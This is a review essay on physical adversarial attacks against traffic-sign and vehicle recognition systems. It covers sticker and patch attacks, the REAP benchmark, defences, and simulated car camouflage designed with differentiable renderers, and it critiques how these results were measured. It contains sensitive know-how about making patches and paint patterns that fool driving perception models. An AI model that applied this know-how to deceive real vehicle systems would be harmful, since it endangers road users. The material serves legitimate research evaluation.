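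The zeros for CNN-STN don't show that it is robust. Both attacks fooled the LISA-trained version on image files, with changes so slight that the signs looked almost normal. Printing and photography probably erased those changes. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest this too, but say it doesn't fully explain the gap between the digital and printed results. (They write that the attacks on CNN-STN worked in three of the four printed cases, while their table lists one.) An attacker could try a stronger pattern.

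The low figures for GTSRB are also ambiguous because they include only cases where a network gave the intended wrong answer, and the group reports that networks trained on GTSRB tended to misclassify even clean image files. None of the networks gave the intended answer for an unaltered stop sign, but they may have made other errors.

As in the RP2 tests, each rate also comes from a single printed pattern. The plain wall and direct approach leave out the angles and backgrounds of a street. The difference between 100% and 1.71% is too large to ignore, but the one between 52% and 61% may not reflect a real effect.

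### What can 40 images show about a defence?

A small test set can give misleading results for defences as well as attacks. Wu and colleagues tested their defence on 40 images of stop signs from LISA, with stickers added by computer in the same places Eykholt and colleagues used. The defence trains the classifier to give the right answer even when an image contains a harmful rectangle. To make each training image, a program tries a grey rectangle at positions two pixels apart, keeps the position that most increases the classifier's error, and fills the rectangle with a computed pattern.

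Under the strongest sticker attack, an undefended LISA-CNN classified 25% of the 40 images correctly. The best version of the defence reached 90.5%. The most successful existing method, which classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most common answer, reached 62.5%.

The improvement over no defence is too large to be due to chance, but the exact accuracy is much less certain. If the images were independent, 36 correct answers out of 40 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 97%, and 25 out of 40 would give 46% to 77%. Since 90.5% of 40 is not a whole number, the published figure is probably an average over several runs. The images may not be independent, because LISA's labelled frames come from video and some of the 40 may show the same physical sign.

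The group chose the best version after seeing the results. It trained four versions with a 7×7-pixel rectangle, varying only the number of steps used to compute the pattern. Accuracy under attack was 85% with 7 steps, 79% with 20, 90.5% with 30 and 88.5% with 50. More steps did not consistently help, so some of this variation is probably chance, and the highest figure likely overstates how well the defence would do on new images.

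Testing only on stop signs also hides the loss of accuracy that the defence causes. The defended classifier still recognised all 40 clean stop signs, but its accuracy on the full validation set of 1,148 images covering 16 sign types fell from 98.69% to 92.51%, which means about 86 errors instead of 15.

The appendix reports a broader test, on 15 types of sign, with a different attack that places a square patch at a random position. When the patch covered 5% of the image, close to the size used in training, a version of the defence classified 90.68% of images correctly, compared with 75.87% for the undefended network. When it covered 25%, accuracy fell to 58.71% with the defence and 22.47% without it.

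Some recent tests are still very small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a defence called LAMDA and a physical test on one Speed Limit 35 sign, with two printed bars covering about 19% of its surface. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 metres and gave the photographs to four networks. The undefended networks were right in 6 of 16 cases and the defended ones in 12 of 16. If the defence had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if the cases were independent, and they are not, because they all come from the same four photographs of one sign. The bars were also designed against other models, so an attacker with access to the defended network might do better.

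### Repeating the sticker attack on new signs

The original RP2 tests used too few patterns to show how often the method succeeds. Zhao and Stamm (2021) provide a better estimate in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*. They bought six American road signs, including a stop sign, a yield sign and two speed limit signs, and attacked each one 15 times, aiming for a different wrong label each time. For each of the 90 attacks, they computed a pattern, projected it onto the real sign and put black and white stickers where the projection showed them.

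The LISA-CNN that Eykholt and colleagues had trained misclassified all 90 altered signs and gave the intended wrong answer for 86 of them (95.56%). The attack worked with almost every pairing of signs that the two researchers tried, so it didn't depend on a lucky pattern or on pairing a stop sign with a speed limit.

However, they photographed the altered signs only from the front and cropped the pictures closely. They had photographed the clean signs from 11 angles, between 50 degrees left and 50 degrees right, and the classifier recognised all 66 of those signs. The 95.56% success rate therefore applies to good viewing conditions, and it can't be compared directly with the 67% to 100% that RP2's stickers achieved against this classifier over 15 camera positions. The test also used only one classifier, which was the easiest to fool in the comparison by Pavlitska and colleagues.

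Zhao and Stamm wanted the photographs mainly for testing defences. They argue that blur, lighting and the camera's sensor change how stickers look, so a defence tuned to clean computer simulations may fail on real pictures. Wu and colleagues instead treat their simulated results as a lower bound on protection, because a real attacker has to cope with printing and changing viewpoints. Printing can weaken an attack, but blur can also make the sign harder for the defended classifier to read. Only photographs of real altered signs show which effect is larger.

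Zhao and Stamm found that several existing defences did badly on the 90 photographs. Strong JPEG compression restored the correct answer in 13% of cases, a method called digital watermarking in 22%, and a method that smooths highly textured areas in none. The last two target the colourful, detailed patches used in other attacks. Plain black and white stickers have little texture, so a defence that searches for texture misses them.

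Zhao and Stamm's defences try to repair or disrupt the areas with stickers, and their success depended heavily on what the defender knew. The best version restored 92% of answers when the defender knew the stickers' exact positions and about 70% when the defender knew only the attack method. It restored 41% when the defender had no information, which would usually be the case for a real car.

Even the 41% is probably a little high, because the two researchers chose the size and number of the repaired areas by trying many combinations on the same photographs. Their check for harm to clean signs also seems very small. For methods without a random element, the published losses in clean accuracy are all 0, 1/6 or 2/6, which suggests that they used one photograph of each of the six signs. A method that misread one clean sign in 20 could easily pass this check.

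### How REAP puts patches on real signs

Photographing hundreds of altered signs takes a lot of work, and pasting a flat square onto a picture looks unrealistic. As a compromise, the REAP benchmark of Hingun and colleagues adds patches by computer to photographs of real street signs, adjusting each patch to the sign's tilt and brightness. The benchmark covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 images from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street images from around the world.

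The classifier that the researchers trained on MTSD to identify sign types was about 98% accurate on its validation images. Many types had fewer than 10 examples, so the main version of REAP keeps only the 100 most common. A simpler version, REAP-S, sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. Signs in a group have a roughly standard size, so the researchers could specify patches in inches. But Vistas doesn't record a sign's real size, and American stop signs alone come in 24, 36 and 48 inches, so the researchers had to assume one size for each type.

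The program needs four reference points on the sign to place a patch. For a stop sign these are four of its corners, and for a round sign they are the ends of the longest and shortest axes of the ellipse in the photograph. The program matches these points to the same four on a flat drawing of the sign to work out how to tilt and stretch the patch. A triangle has only three corners, which are enough to work out the rotation, stretch and slant, but not how much smaller the far side of a tilted sign looks. Patches on triangular signs are therefore slightly less accurate.

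The program then adjusts the brightness of each pixel P in the patch:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

The method estimates α and β from the sign itself. β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus β. If these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.6 for a sign in shade, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then β is 0.1 and α is 0.5. A white part of the patch becomes 0.6 and a black part becomes 0.1, so the patch loses half of its contrast, as a printed one would in the same shade. Since one pair of values applies to the whole sign, the method can't reproduce a shadow that falls across half of it.

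Both steps are simple enough that an attacker can optimise a pattern through them. The attacker's program can calculate how a small change in the patch alters the final image and, in turn, the detector's output.

Hingun and colleagues checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs. They took 11 signs, one from each REAP-S group, to four scenes with different lighting and photographed each with and without a printed patch. They then added the patch by computer to the picture without one and compared the result with the real photograph. The average error in the position of the patch's corners was 1.13 when they used the full perspective and 1.72 when they only moved and scaled the patch. The average colour error was 0.110 for the brightness method and 0.113 for a more complicated method that fitted a curve to the colours.

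The check supports the geometry and lighting, but it has two weaknesses. The group chose the 20% level because it gave the lowest error on these same 44 pairs. The errors also measure only how similar the patches look, and a small difference in colour could still change a detector's output. A stronger check would compare how often the real and computer-added patches fool the same detector.

### What REAP found about attacks and defences

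The group attacked three detectors trained on MTSD: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO. It computed one patch for each type of sign, assuming that an attacker would want to print one design and use it on many signs. The small patch was a 10-inch (25 cm) square and the large one was two 10×20-inch rectangles. On a 36-inch stop sign, the small patch would cover about 9% of the surface and the large one 37%.

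The group also retrained each detector on images with newly computed patches, a defence called adversarial training. The table shows attack success rates in REAP-S next to those for patches that the group designed and tested on drawn signs.

| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
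| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, retrained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, retrained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, retrained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

Attacks succeeded more often on drawn signs than on photographed ones in every case. The types of sign that were easiest to attack as drawings were often not the easiest in photographs, so the drawings were also a poor guide to which signs were vulnerable. Lighting explains a good part of the gap. Leaving out the brightness adjustment while keeping the real photographs raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. An unadjusted patch keeps its full contrast however dim the scene is, an advantage that a printed patch wouldn't have. The tilt of the patch mattered less.

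Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than earlier work suggested, and their results support this well for small patches. In the main version of REAP, with 100 sign types, Faster R-CNN missed or misnamed 4.3% of signs without a patch and 15.4% with a small one. But a large patch raised the figure to 50%, and on the simpler version it fooled all three original detectors more than 80% of the time. Hingun and colleagues say that earlier sticker attacks covered about as much of the sign as their large patch, so much of the apparent drop in danger comes from testing smaller patches. They rightly add that such a large patch is easy to notice, but Eykholt and colleagues expected people to see their stickers and dismiss them as graffiti.

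The benchmark may also underestimate a determined attacker, who could design a patch for one particular sign instead of a whole type. When Hingun and colleagues tried this with small patches on the retrained detectors, the success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 0.1% to 2.7% on DINO. These rates are still low and are the best evidence in the paper that retraining works. But they call their conclusion tentative, because researchers have often trusted a defence until someone designed a better attack against it.

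In the 100-type version, the retrained DINO detector oddly missed or misnamed more clean signs (9.4%) than signs with a small patch (1.8%). The group suspects that the detector adapted too closely to the patches in its training. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, since every patch in its training data was on one. If so, it might report a sign when a patch is on a blank wall, and a test that only puts patches on signs would not reveal this.

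The paper is inconsistent about how retraining affects performance on clean images. Its conclusion mentions a loss of about 5 points of mAP, but in the 100-type results all three retrained detectors did as well as before or better. The loss may apply only to the simpler version.

### Public photographs of attacked signs

AdvNet, a public dataset hosted by the University of Pennsylvania, contains photographs of real traffic signs with and without stickers designed using RP2. The project page doesn't give the number of images or describe the distances and lighting, so a user would have to work these out from the files before relying on any success rate. Zhao and Stamm also released their 90 photographs, which have a clearer design because each covers a different pair of correct answer and attacker's intended answer.

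Collections like these are useful for building alarms for altered signs. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, describe one called VisionGuard. It runs the classifier on an image twice, the second time after changing the brightness. A normal sign should get nearly the same answer both times, while the effect of stickers is often less stable. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a chosen threshold, the program raises the alarm. Its designers need pictures of both clean and altered signs to choose a threshold that catches attacks without causing too many false alarms.

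Kaur and colleagues extended the method to video by raising the alarm only if at least half of the recent frames look suspicious. If the program judged each frame correctly 70% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of 11 frames would be right about 92% of the time. If it judged only 40% of frames correctly, the majority would be right about 25% of the time, so voting would make the alarm less accurate. The real gain from voting will be smaller than this calculation suggests because the same glare or shadow can affect neighbouring frames, so their errors are not independent. Measuring the difference requires video rather than separate still photographs, which is why Kaur and colleagues tested their alarm on videos of clean and altered signs.

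Photographs of attacked signs are limited because researchers cannot change the patch afterwards. Hingun and colleagues make this criticism of APRICOT, an older set of about 1,000 street and indoor scenes with printed patches. The stickers in AdvNet and in Zhao and Stamm's set were likewise computed for one attack method. Zhao and Stamm's stickers were also computed for LISA-CNN, so a new classifier may resist them only because it differs from that model. REAP avoids this problem by letting researchers compute a new patch for each model they test, but the printed patch is only simulated.

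GTSRB-IR-100, which Zimmer and colleagues released with their 2025 attack, shows signs with and without near-infrared light, so it covers an attack that needs no stickers. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training data to suit the camera. They built CompGTSRB by pasting GTSRB signs onto backgrounds from the camera of a small research car, matching each sign's brightness to its background and reproducing the lens distortion. CompGTSRB contains no attacked signs, but a detector trained on it should be suited to the view from that car.

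The group then computed patches that looked roughly like a peacock, a dog or a bear, printed them in three sizes and put them on a stop sign. It also tested plain white and black squares of the same sizes, a control that many attack papers omit. At 30 cm, the detector's confidence in the stop sign was 0.78 without a patch. The large animal patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36, the white square by 0.27 and the black square by 0.23. At 60 cm, the black square lowered confidence more than any animal patch did. Averaged over the five distances up to 90 cm, the large animal patches lowered confidence by 0.16 to 0.18 and the plain squares by 0.15 to 0.16.

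Most of the effect in this test therefore came from covering part of the sign, which needs no computing. These figures are drops in confidence, so a sign whose score falls from 0.78 to 0.42 may still count as detected, depending on the threshold. The patches might have done better against a detector trained on ordinary photographs, but the group didn't test one, so the effect of matching the training data to the camera is unknown.

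## Which photograph datasets of cars are used, and for what?

"Car recognition" can mean any of three tasks. One is naming the make and model of a car in a photograph that shows little else. Another is finding the cars in a street scene and drawing a box around each. The third is estimating each car's size, heading and 3D position relative to the vehicle carrying the camera. An attack on one task may not matter for another, because a driving system that mistakes a Honda for a Toyota can still brake for it.

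### Make and model

Stanford Cars contains 16,185 photographs from Flickr, Google and Bing. Krause, Deng and colleagues write in *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars* that their first difficulty was deciding what counts as a separate type of car, because car websites list versions that differ only in their engines. They took a list of all types made since 1990, merged types whose example pictures a program found nearly identical, and sampled 197 of those that remained.

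Paid online workers who had passed a hard test then judged whether each candidate photograph showed the right type of car, and a program estimated how reliable each worker was. Workers also drew a box around each car. The group removed near-duplicates to reduce the risk of near-copies ending up in both the training and test sets. They did this again after cropping, because one web picture is often a zoomed-out copy of another.

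The released version has 196 types, one fewer than in the paper. PyTorch, a machine learning library, lists 8,144 training images and 8,041 test images, which gives about 42 training images per type. Each image shows a single car, and the types come from 49 makes, according to *An Analysis of Multi-Task Architectures for the Hierarchic Multi-Label Problem* (2026). The same model from two years can count as two types, so an attack can be scored as successful even if it changes only the predicted year.

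The original download address for Stanford Cars no longer works. IamMohitM (2023) reported the fault to PyTorch's developers in April 2023 in *Stanford cars download url is broken*, and PyTorch has since disabled its automatic download. Copies still circulate, and a research library from galilai-group offers one with the same number of training and test images as the original.

CompCars is much larger, with 208,826 images according to Yang, Luo and colleagues' *A Large-Scale Car Dataset for Fine-Grained Categorization and Verification* (2015). Of these, 136,727 are web photographs of whole cars, 27,618 are close-ups of parts such as headlights, and 44,481 come from surveillance cameras. The web photographs cover 1,716 models from 163 makes. The official page, MMLAB's *The Comprehensive Cars (CompCars) dataset* (2015), lists 50,000 surveillance images, but the paper's three figures add up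 to its total. The page still offers the data, for non-commercial research only.

Yang and colleagues criticise Stanford Cars for showing most cars from the front and side at once. They labelled the viewpoint of nearly all their own whole-car web photographs: 49,301 front-side, 31,150 rear-side, 23,551 side, 18,431 front and 13,513 rear. Their surveillance images show only the front, so they could help test whether a pattern defeats a camera facing oncoming traffic, but not one filming cars from behind or above.

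Viewpoint matters even without an attack. Classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained on a single viewpoint named the correct model for 43% to 60% of cars, compared with 76.7% for one trained on all five. (The last classifier also had more photographs to learn from.)

### An attack on Stanford Cars

Stanford Cars is a regular test set in attack research, while CompCars seems to be rarely used. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020), which claims to be the first study of attacks on classifiers that separate closely related types, included Stanford Cars, and *IDATA* (2026) still uses it.

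Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, give detailed results for a transfer attack. Their surrogate model, VGG16, processes an image in layers. One of these layers has 512 channels, each of which responds to a certain kind of pattern, such as vertical stripes. Earlier attacks tried to disturb the whole layer at once, but mostly changed a few similar channels. Nakka and Alahi instead trained a separate network for each chosen channel to alter images so as to maximise

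$$\lVert f_l^{\,j}(x) - f_l^{\,j}(x_a) \rVert_2^2$$

Here x is the original image, x_a is the altered one, and f_l^j is the response of channel j in layer l. A larger value means the alteration disturbed the channel more. Once trained, such a network can alter any new photograph in a single pass.

Fully training 512 of these networks would have taken too much computing, so the two researchers trained each one briefly, kept the 40 that transferred best to another model, and trained those on all of ImageNet, a general image collection. They needed no car dataset to build the attack, and used Stanford Cars only to train the three classifiers under attack and to score the result. The table shows the share of test images that each classifier still identified correctly.

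| Classifier | Clean images | 1 altered copy | 10 altered copies | 40 altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.25% | 23.58% | 5.05% | 2.77% |
| SENet154 | 93.36% | 49.30% | 19.08% | 15.04% |
| SE-ResNet101 | 92.97% | 60.59% | 40.09% | 28.32% |

With 10 or 40 copies, the attack counts as successful if at least one copy fools the classifier, so an attacker would have to submit the copies and see the answers. The one-copy column is the fairest test of transfer, and its results vary widely between classifiers. An earlier method, FACL, did better than NAT on two of the three classifiers, leaving accuracies of 19.72% on ResNet-50 and 48.51% on SE-ResNet101. The results for 40 copies are less certain, because they average 15.4% here but another table in the paper gives 7.9% for what appears to be the same test.

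In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), a white-box attack cut the accuracy of CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, from 52.07% to 0.00% on Stanford Cars. The paper's defence raised it to 24.57%.

Both studies altered image files, not real cars. Nakka and Alahi allowed each colour value to change by at most 10, normally on a scale of 0 to 255, and the change could cover the background as well as the car. A painter could not reproduce that on a street, so the results provide little evidence about whether someone could defeat a make-and-model classifier with paint. They do show that these classifiers are fragile, which could matter if they are used, as Yang and colleagues suggest, to charge tolls by vehicle type or to track a car when a camera cannot read its number plate.

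### Finding and locating cars in traffic

Ready-made car detectors are also commonly trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. "Car" is one of its 80 object types, separate from "truck" and "bus", and its 2017 training set has roughly 44,000 cars labelled with boxes and masks. Many are small or partly hidden in the background. The labels don't give a car's distance or heading.

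KITTI contains images taken from a car driving in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, in daylight. Its object detection benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images from a forward-facing camera. A lidar recorded distances at the same time, so the labels include both 2D and 3D boxes. KITTI counts a car detection as correct only if its intersection over union with the labeled box is at least 0.7, rather than the more common 0.5, so an attack that merely displaces boxes will look stronger on KITTI.

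BDD100K is more varied than KITTI, with 100,000 dashboard videos from the United States, each about 40 seconds long. Its main detection set labels one frame from each video, and these frames contain about a million cars. Researchers can use its weather and time-of-day labels to check whether an adversarial patch that works in sunshine also works in rain or at night, which they cannot do with KITTI. However, a single labelled frame shows each car from only one position, and the bounding boxes are two-dimensional.

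nuScenes is designed for the 3D task. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, filmed in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras that together cover every direction. Annotators drew 3D boxes twice a second. The usual score depends on how far the predicted centre of a car is from its true centre on the ground. The same measure appears in simulated tests by Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, who also store their rendered images in the nuScenes format.

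The three driving datasets are free for non-commercial research. The table compares them with the other collections.

| Dataset | Task | Images | Views of the cars | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | make and model | 16,185 | mostly front-side | type, box |
| CompCars | make and model | 136,727 of whole cars from the web; 44,481 from surveillance | five viewpoints; surveillance front only | type; box; viewpoint for web images |
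| COCO, car class | detection | about 118,000 for training, of all subjects | any, unlabelled | box, mask |
| KITTI | detection, 3D location | 14,999 | from a forward-facing camera | box, 3D box |
| BDD100K | detection | 100,000 labelled frames | from a dashboard camera | box, weather, time of day |
| nuScenes | 3D location | about 240,000 labelled | from six cameras around a car | 3D box |

### A patch tested on COCO

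In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a patch called AdvAD to work on several detectors. They optimised it against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, using photographs from INRIA, a pedestrian-detection dataset. Their program puts the patch at the centre of each detected object and scales it to the object's size. The table shows mAP on COCO, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. AdvPatch is an earlier method, here optimised on YOLOv5 alone.

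| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 | 54.24 |
| Plain white | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 | 50.48 |
| AdvPatch | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 | 32.09 |
| AdvAD | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 | 28.32 |

The computed pattern clearly matters here, since the detectors scored roughly half as high with it as with a plain grey patch. In the small-car test by D'Urso and colleagues, by contrast, plain squares worked almost as well as computed ones.

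The evidence that AdvAD transfers to unseen detectors is more limited, because SSD is the only detector in the table that the group did not use to design it. AdvAD did better than AdvPatch on SSD by about 5 points. But when the group designed the patch on YOLOv5 and SSD, the unseen detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 33.87, slightly higher than with AdvPatch, so using two detectors doesn't always produce a patch that transfers better. The group also credits a method that adjusts each detector's weight during optimisation, but removing it changed each score by less than 0.4 points.

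Despite the paper's title, these figures are weak evidence about driving because they average over all of COCO's object types, including animals and furniture, and the paper gives no separate result for cars. The group also photographed printed patches on real vehicles and people, but published example pictures rather than success rates. A more relevant test would put the patch only on cars in BDD100K and report the share the detector misses by day and by night.

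Cao and colleagues filmed from a moving car, but their target was a pedestrian wearing a patch printed on A4 paper on the chest. The YOLOv4-tiny detector missed the pedestrian for more than 2 seconds over the last 4 metres, but detected them reliably when the paper was blank. The car took over 2 seconds to cover those 4 metres, an average speed of less than 7.2 km/h, so the test doesn't show what would happen at normal driving speed.

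### Why photographs cannot show a repainted car from every side

REAP can fit a patch to a photographed sign from four reference points because the sign is flat. If (u, v) is a point on a drawing of the sign, its position (x, y) in the photograph is

$$x = \frac{h_1u + h_2v + h_3}{h_7u + h_8v + 1}, \qquad y = \frac{h_4u + h_5v + h_6}{h_7u + h_8v + 1}$$

The eight numbers h₁ to h₈ describe the camera's view of the sign. Each point identified in both the drawing and the photograph gives two equations, so four points are enough to find all eight numbers. The formula then gives the position of every other point of the patch in the photograph, and researchers can put the same patch on any number of photographs of that type of sign.

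No single set of eight numbers works for a car, because the door and the bonnet face different ways and a curved wing changes direction from one point to the next. To repaint the car correctly, a program needs the shape of the whole surface and the camera's position relative to it, and an ordinary photograph records neither. At least one side of the car is also out of view, so the photograph can't show how a pattern there would look.

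Stanford Cars may have 80 pictures of one model, but they show different cars from many owners and sellers, with different colours, wheels and lighting. A researcher could paste a pattern onto the left door in one picture and onto the rear in another. Because the pictures don't share a common surface, the two pieces might not form one design that somebody could paint on a real car.

In *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization*, Krause, Stark and colleagues (2013) tried to recover the 3D shape of cars from photographs. They rendered 41 computer models of cars from 144 directions and trained classifiers to find the models and viewpoints that best matched a photograph. This helped them compare features such as grilles across views, but they describe the resulting geometry as rough. Rough geometry may be enough to identify a car, but painted lines that cross from a door to a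 wing need a more exact surface.

The 3D boxes in KITTI and nuScenes help more, because they link several images of the same car. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier attacks that used such labels to keep a flat patch consistent across several cameras. But a box fits the car only roughly. Suppose part of the bodywork lies 30 cm inside the face of the box, and a program draws the pattern on that face. The pattern appears in the right place to a camera looking straight at the face, but 30 cm too far along the car to a camera at 45 degrees. As the camera moves, the pattern slides over the bodywork, unlike real paint.

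Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing flat targets. In their simulated tests, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues put AdvAD on the backs and sides of trucks because a flat patch fits there. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) explains that even a small patch is hard to place on an ordinary car in surveillance footage, because the car's parts change in size and angle and move within the box around the car as it drives through the picture. Lyu and colleagues explain that patches fail from some angles because they leave most of the car unpainted.

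## Why are most attacks that repaint a car tested in simulation?

To compare ten paint patterns on a real car, researchers would have to repaint it ten times and photograph it from every side in sun, fog, rain and darkness. In a driving simulator, they only have to swap one image file. A simulator also provides the exact shape of the bodywork and the camera's position relative to it, which ordinary photographs lack. The groups discussed below use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, or cars and streets taken from it. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, software for making video games.

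### How researchers make a CARLA test set

In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure. They covered a car in CARLA with the pattern under test and moved a virtual camera around it, taking a picture every 20 degrees. They repeated the circle for every combination of 10 camera angles (from level with the car to directly overhead), 4 distances (from 5 to 20 metres) and 6 kinds of weather and light, which gives 18 × 10 × 4 × 6 = 4,320 images per pattern. They then ran six COCO-trained detectors on the images and calculated AP@0.5, the usual detection score.

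The group did this for nine attacks and the car's normal paint, which took 43,200 images in total. Every pattern appears in the same views, so a difference in score between two patterns must come from the paint. On a real street, the light and traffic would change between paint jobs.

### Why the attack needs a differentiable renderer

CARLA can produce test images, but to design a pattern the attacker also needs to know how each part of the paint affects the detector. The paint is stored as a texture, a flat image that wraps around the 3D model of the car. In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the texture has 512×512 points with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. To work out how to change them, a program calculates

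$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial T}$$

Here T is the texture, I is the rendered image, and L measures how confidently the detector still finds the car. Suppose making one pixel a unit brighter raises L by 0.02. The car is in shade, so making the paint a unit brighter makes the pixel only 0.6 units brighter. Brighter paint then raises L by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 per unit, so the program darkens the paint at that point to lower L.

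The detector supplies the first factor, but the simulator does not supply the second. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALLUDE* that Unreal Engine is not differentiable, so a program cannot trace an error in the picture back to the texture. The program could instead change one number in the texture at a time and render the scene again, but a single step would take 786,432 renderings.

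A differentiable renderer provides the missing factor. Outlines are difficult because an ordinary renderer assigns each pixel entirely to the car or entirely to the background, and the sudden jump between the two has no useful slope. Liu and colleagues' renderer blends them gradually, so a pixel near the outline might be 70% car and 30% background.

At each step of the design, the program renders the car with the current paint and pastes it into a street scene from CARLA:

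$$I = S \cdot R(M, T, \varphi) + (1 - S) \cdot I_B$$

R is the differentiable renderer, M the shape of the car, φ the camera's position and I_B the background. The mask S is 1 where the car is and 0 elsewhere. The program runs the detector on I, traces the error back to T, adjusts the paint and repeats this for other views. This is also expectation over transformation, but the views come from a 3D model instead of a distorted photograph. To test the finished texture, the researchers load it into CARLA, which renders the paint with its own light and shadows.

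### What FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA changed

An earlier attack, CAMOU, worked around the problem by training a neural network to imitate the simulator's pictures and tracing the error back through that network. Later methods used differentiable renderers and were mostly designed to make the repainted car look more realistic. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work, as do Lou and colleagues.

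FCA (2022) extended the pattern over the car's whole outer surface so that it would work from more sides and when part of the car was hidden. Its renderer could not reproduce complex effects of the surroundings. DTA (2022) added a trained network that reproduces effects such as shadows on the repainted car. ACTIVE (2023) projected the pattern onto the bodywork from three directions, which made it easier to use the same pattern on different vehicles. It also took account of background colours. RAUCA (2024) returned to a texture fitted to one car and added a network that extracts light and weather from the CARLA scene and applies them to the paint.

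Liang and colleagues instead changed how the program combines the texture adjustments it computes from different views. A distant car covers few pixels, so many points of its texture fall between pixels and receive no adjustment. The program therefore copies the adjustment from the nearest point that received one, if that point is close enough.

The program also has to handle views that need opposite changes to the texture. Suppose the view in which the attack is failing most needs a change of (2, 0) at two points of the texture, and another view needs (−1, 1). The plain average is (0.5, 0.5), so the second view cancels much of the change the first one needs. The program removes the part of the second change that opposes the first, leaving (0, 1), and the average becomes (1, 0.5). On YOLOv3, the detector used to design the pattern, the two techniques together lowered AP@0.5 from 11.75% to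 2.16%. Copying adjustments alone lowered it to 3.45%, so copying accounted for most of the drop.

### One comparison on the same car

Liang and colleagues put their own pattern and five earlier ones on the same Audi E-Tron in CARLA. At each of eight camera angles (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 45 and 60 degrees above the horizontal), they took about 180 pictures, one every 2 degrees around the car. The table gives AP@0.5 in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two middle columns are averages calculated from the group's results for each angle.

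| Paint | YOLOv3, all eight angles | YOLOv3, 0° and 5° | YOLOv3, 45° and 60° | Faster R-CNN, all angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.2 | 98.4 | 65.4 | 95.7 |
| DAS (2021) | 86.8 | 94.5 | 59.4 | 85.8 |
| FCA | 52.6 | 83.4 | 6.9 | 68.0 |
| DTA | 54.5 | 70.4 | 11.3 | 66.2 |
| ACTIVE | 32.2 | 65.7 | 0.0 | 46.1 |
| RAUCA | 13.2 | 30.9 | 0.8 | 23.3 |
| Liang and colleagues | 2.2 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 14.6 |

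The newer methods are clearly stronger overall, and they also work on Faster R-CNN, which the group did not use to design its pattern. However, the YOLOv3 averages match the group's separate results for sunset at 10 metres, and FCA, DTA and RAUCA worked best at sunset out of five lighting and weather conditions. The car with RAUCA's pattern scored 29.6% at noon, compared with 13.2% at sunset.

The detectors in this comparison are also fairly old. Lou and colleagues tested patterns designed on YOLOv3 against two larger and more recent models, DINO and GLIP. Their own pattern, the strongest of the nine, reduced AP@0.5 from 89.9% to 74.2% on DINO and from 93.9% to 67.5% on GLIP. The same pattern reduced AP@0.5 to 2.3% on YOLOv3. An attacker could design a pattern on one of the newer models, but success against YOLOv3 is weak evidence that those models are vulnerable.

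### How the choice of views changes the score

A camera behind the windscreen is only slightly higher than the middle of the car ahead, so at 10 metres it looks down at about 3 or 4 degrees. The 0° and 5° column is therefore the relevant one for a following car. FCA lowers the score only from 98.4% to 83.4% at those angles, though its overall average of 52.6% makes the attack look much stronger. Liang and colleagues think low views are harder for an attacker because they show unpainted parts such as the tyres, which help the detector recognise a car.

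The choice of camera angles can reverse the ranking of two attacks. FCA narrowly beats DTA overall across the eight angles and clearly beats it at 45° and 60°, but DTA is stronger at 0° and 5°. DTA would therefore rank as more dangerous in a study of cameras on the road, while FCA would rank higher in a study of cameras on tall poles. At 10 metres, an angle of 60° puts the camera almost 9 metres above the car.

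High angles also lower the score for normal paint, as the table shows. This effect is much larger in the test by Lou and colleagues, where half of the ten angles are 50° or more. At 90°, the camera looks straight down, so all 18 positions around the car give the same view of the roof, only rotated. Their normally painted car scored 52.5% on YOLOv3, compared with 90.2% in the other test.

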